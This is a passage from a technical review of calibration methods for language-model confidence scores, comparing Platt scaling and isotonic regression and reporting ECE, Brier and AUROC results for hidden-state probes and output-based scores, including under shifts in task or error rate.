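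Platt scaling needs fewer labels than isotonic regression because it estimates only two numbers. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about five percentage points with 100 labels and about 1.5 points with 1,000. Isotonic regression estimates each step of its curve from the answers in that step alone, so ten steps with a standard error of three points each would need more than 2,000 labels. The ends of the curve are especially unreliable. For example, if the highest-scoring answer in the recalibration set is right, every new answer with an equal or higher score gets a probability of 1.

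*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an error score from hidden states and token probabilities, then recalibrates it with a two-parameter Platt-type curve. This curve suits the small recalibration set of 103 to 123 labeled answers. On 1,024 test questions per setting, the method's Brier scores ranged from 0.117 to 0.194 and were the lowest of the methods compared in each setting. The paper reports Brier scores only after recalibration, so the size of any improvement is unknown. It also uses the recalibration answers for model selection, so the recalibrated probabilities may be slightly overconfident.

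They required the slope to be positive, which makes the recalibration curve strictly increasing. Recalibration therefore keeps the answers in the same order and doesn't change AUROC or AURC. A negative slope would reverse the order. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair of answers, but its flat steps create ties, so AUROC on new answers can rise or fall slightly.

### Hidden-state probes before and after Platt scaling

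Shi, Christ and colleagues measured calibration before and after Platt scaling for two dense probes and four scores based on the model's output. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network with two hidden layers. Both read the hidden state halfway through the language model, at the last token of the answer. Two of the output-based scores come from asking the model the same question five times. Agreement is how often it gives the same answer, and entropy measures how much the answers vary.

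| Score | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Agreement | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

Both probes needed recalibration. Platt scaling halved the linear probe's ECE and cut the neural network's by more than two thirds. The Brier scores improved much less, by 7% and 3%, because most of each score was refinement error, which recalibration can't remove.

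After Platt scaling, the linear probe had the highest ECE of the six scores but the lowest Brier score. It seems to contain slightly more information about errors than the others, even though its probabilities are less accurate on average. But the differences in Brier score are small, and the linear probe's is only 0.003 lower than that of "computed confidence". Entropy had by far the worst ECE before Platt scaling and one of the best afterwards. High entropy means the model is unsure, so raw entropy probably ran in the wrong direction for a confidence score.

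The probes' advantage in ECE over output-based scores disappeared once both had access to labels, as with the Bayesian Linear Lens. This matters for interpreting results without recalibration, such as those of Sarfati and colleagues, who compared the raw output of dense probes with the confidence that three models stated in words.

| Model | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
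| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the stated confidence on all three models, but they were trained on thousands of labelled forecasts. On Eternis-Forecaster, the two scores ranked forecasts equally well, so Platt scaling the stated confidence might have removed the whole difference in calibration. On the GLM models, the probes also ranked forecasts better, an advantage that recalibrating the stated confidence could not remove. When the researchers excluded forecasts whose reasoning already contained an answer or a stated probability, this advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer statistically significant for GLM-4.7-Flash.

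The Eternis-Forecaster probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, which may be no larger than a perfectly calibrated probe would get on the same test. The test's 3,020 forecasts were ten attempts at each of 302 questions. A perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.02 if all the forecasts were independent, and about 0.06 if the ten attempts at each question always succeeded or failed together.

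All of these probes are dense. Sparse probes go through the same kind of recalibration, but the Bayesian Linear Lens is the only sparse system with a published ECE from both before and after recalibration.

### When the task or the error rate changes

Combining several tasks in one test can hide serious miscalibration. Suppose half the answers come from a trivia dataset and half from a law dataset, and every answer gets a confidence score of 0.7. If 90% of the trivia answers and 50% of the law answers are right, overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is zero even though the score is 20 points too low on trivia and 20 points too high on law.

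Shi, Christ and colleagues found this pattern in output-based scores. When they fitted one recalibration curve to all the datasets together, the overall ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. However, small samples inflate the figures for individual datasets. A fine-tuned confidence estimator had an overall ECE of 0.093 and an average of 0.171 within datasets, but the test had only 536 answers in seven datasets, about 77 each. With 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have an ECE of about 0.14 on 77 answers.

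Such errors can affect decisions. The same researchers used confidence scores to choose between a human's answer and the model's. On two datasets, the neural-network probe's confidence after Platt scaling was always lower than the human's, so the system chose the human's answer every time.

Calibration also tends to worsen on new sources. The Eternis-Forecaster probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, against 0.270 for the best-calibrated alternative, a token-probability score, even after isotonic regression. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence accurately, the recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143),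 but the probe still ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, a token-probability score.

The remedy depends on what has changed. If only the error rate has changed, it is enough to add the new rate's log odds to the predicted log odds of an error and subtract the old rate's. Estimating the new rate takes a few labels. With 100 labelled answers and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of three percentage points.

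Changing the intercept isn't enough if the signals relate differently to correctness on the new task. Fitting both the intercept α and the slope β to labelled answers from that task can reveal this. A slope near 1 with a shifted intercept suggests that the main problem is a change in the error rate. A slope well below 1 means the signals are weaker evidence than they were in training, and a slope near zero means the scores contain almost no information about whether the new answers are correct. With 100 labels, the standard error of the slope is typically around 0.2, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from zero but not from 0.8.
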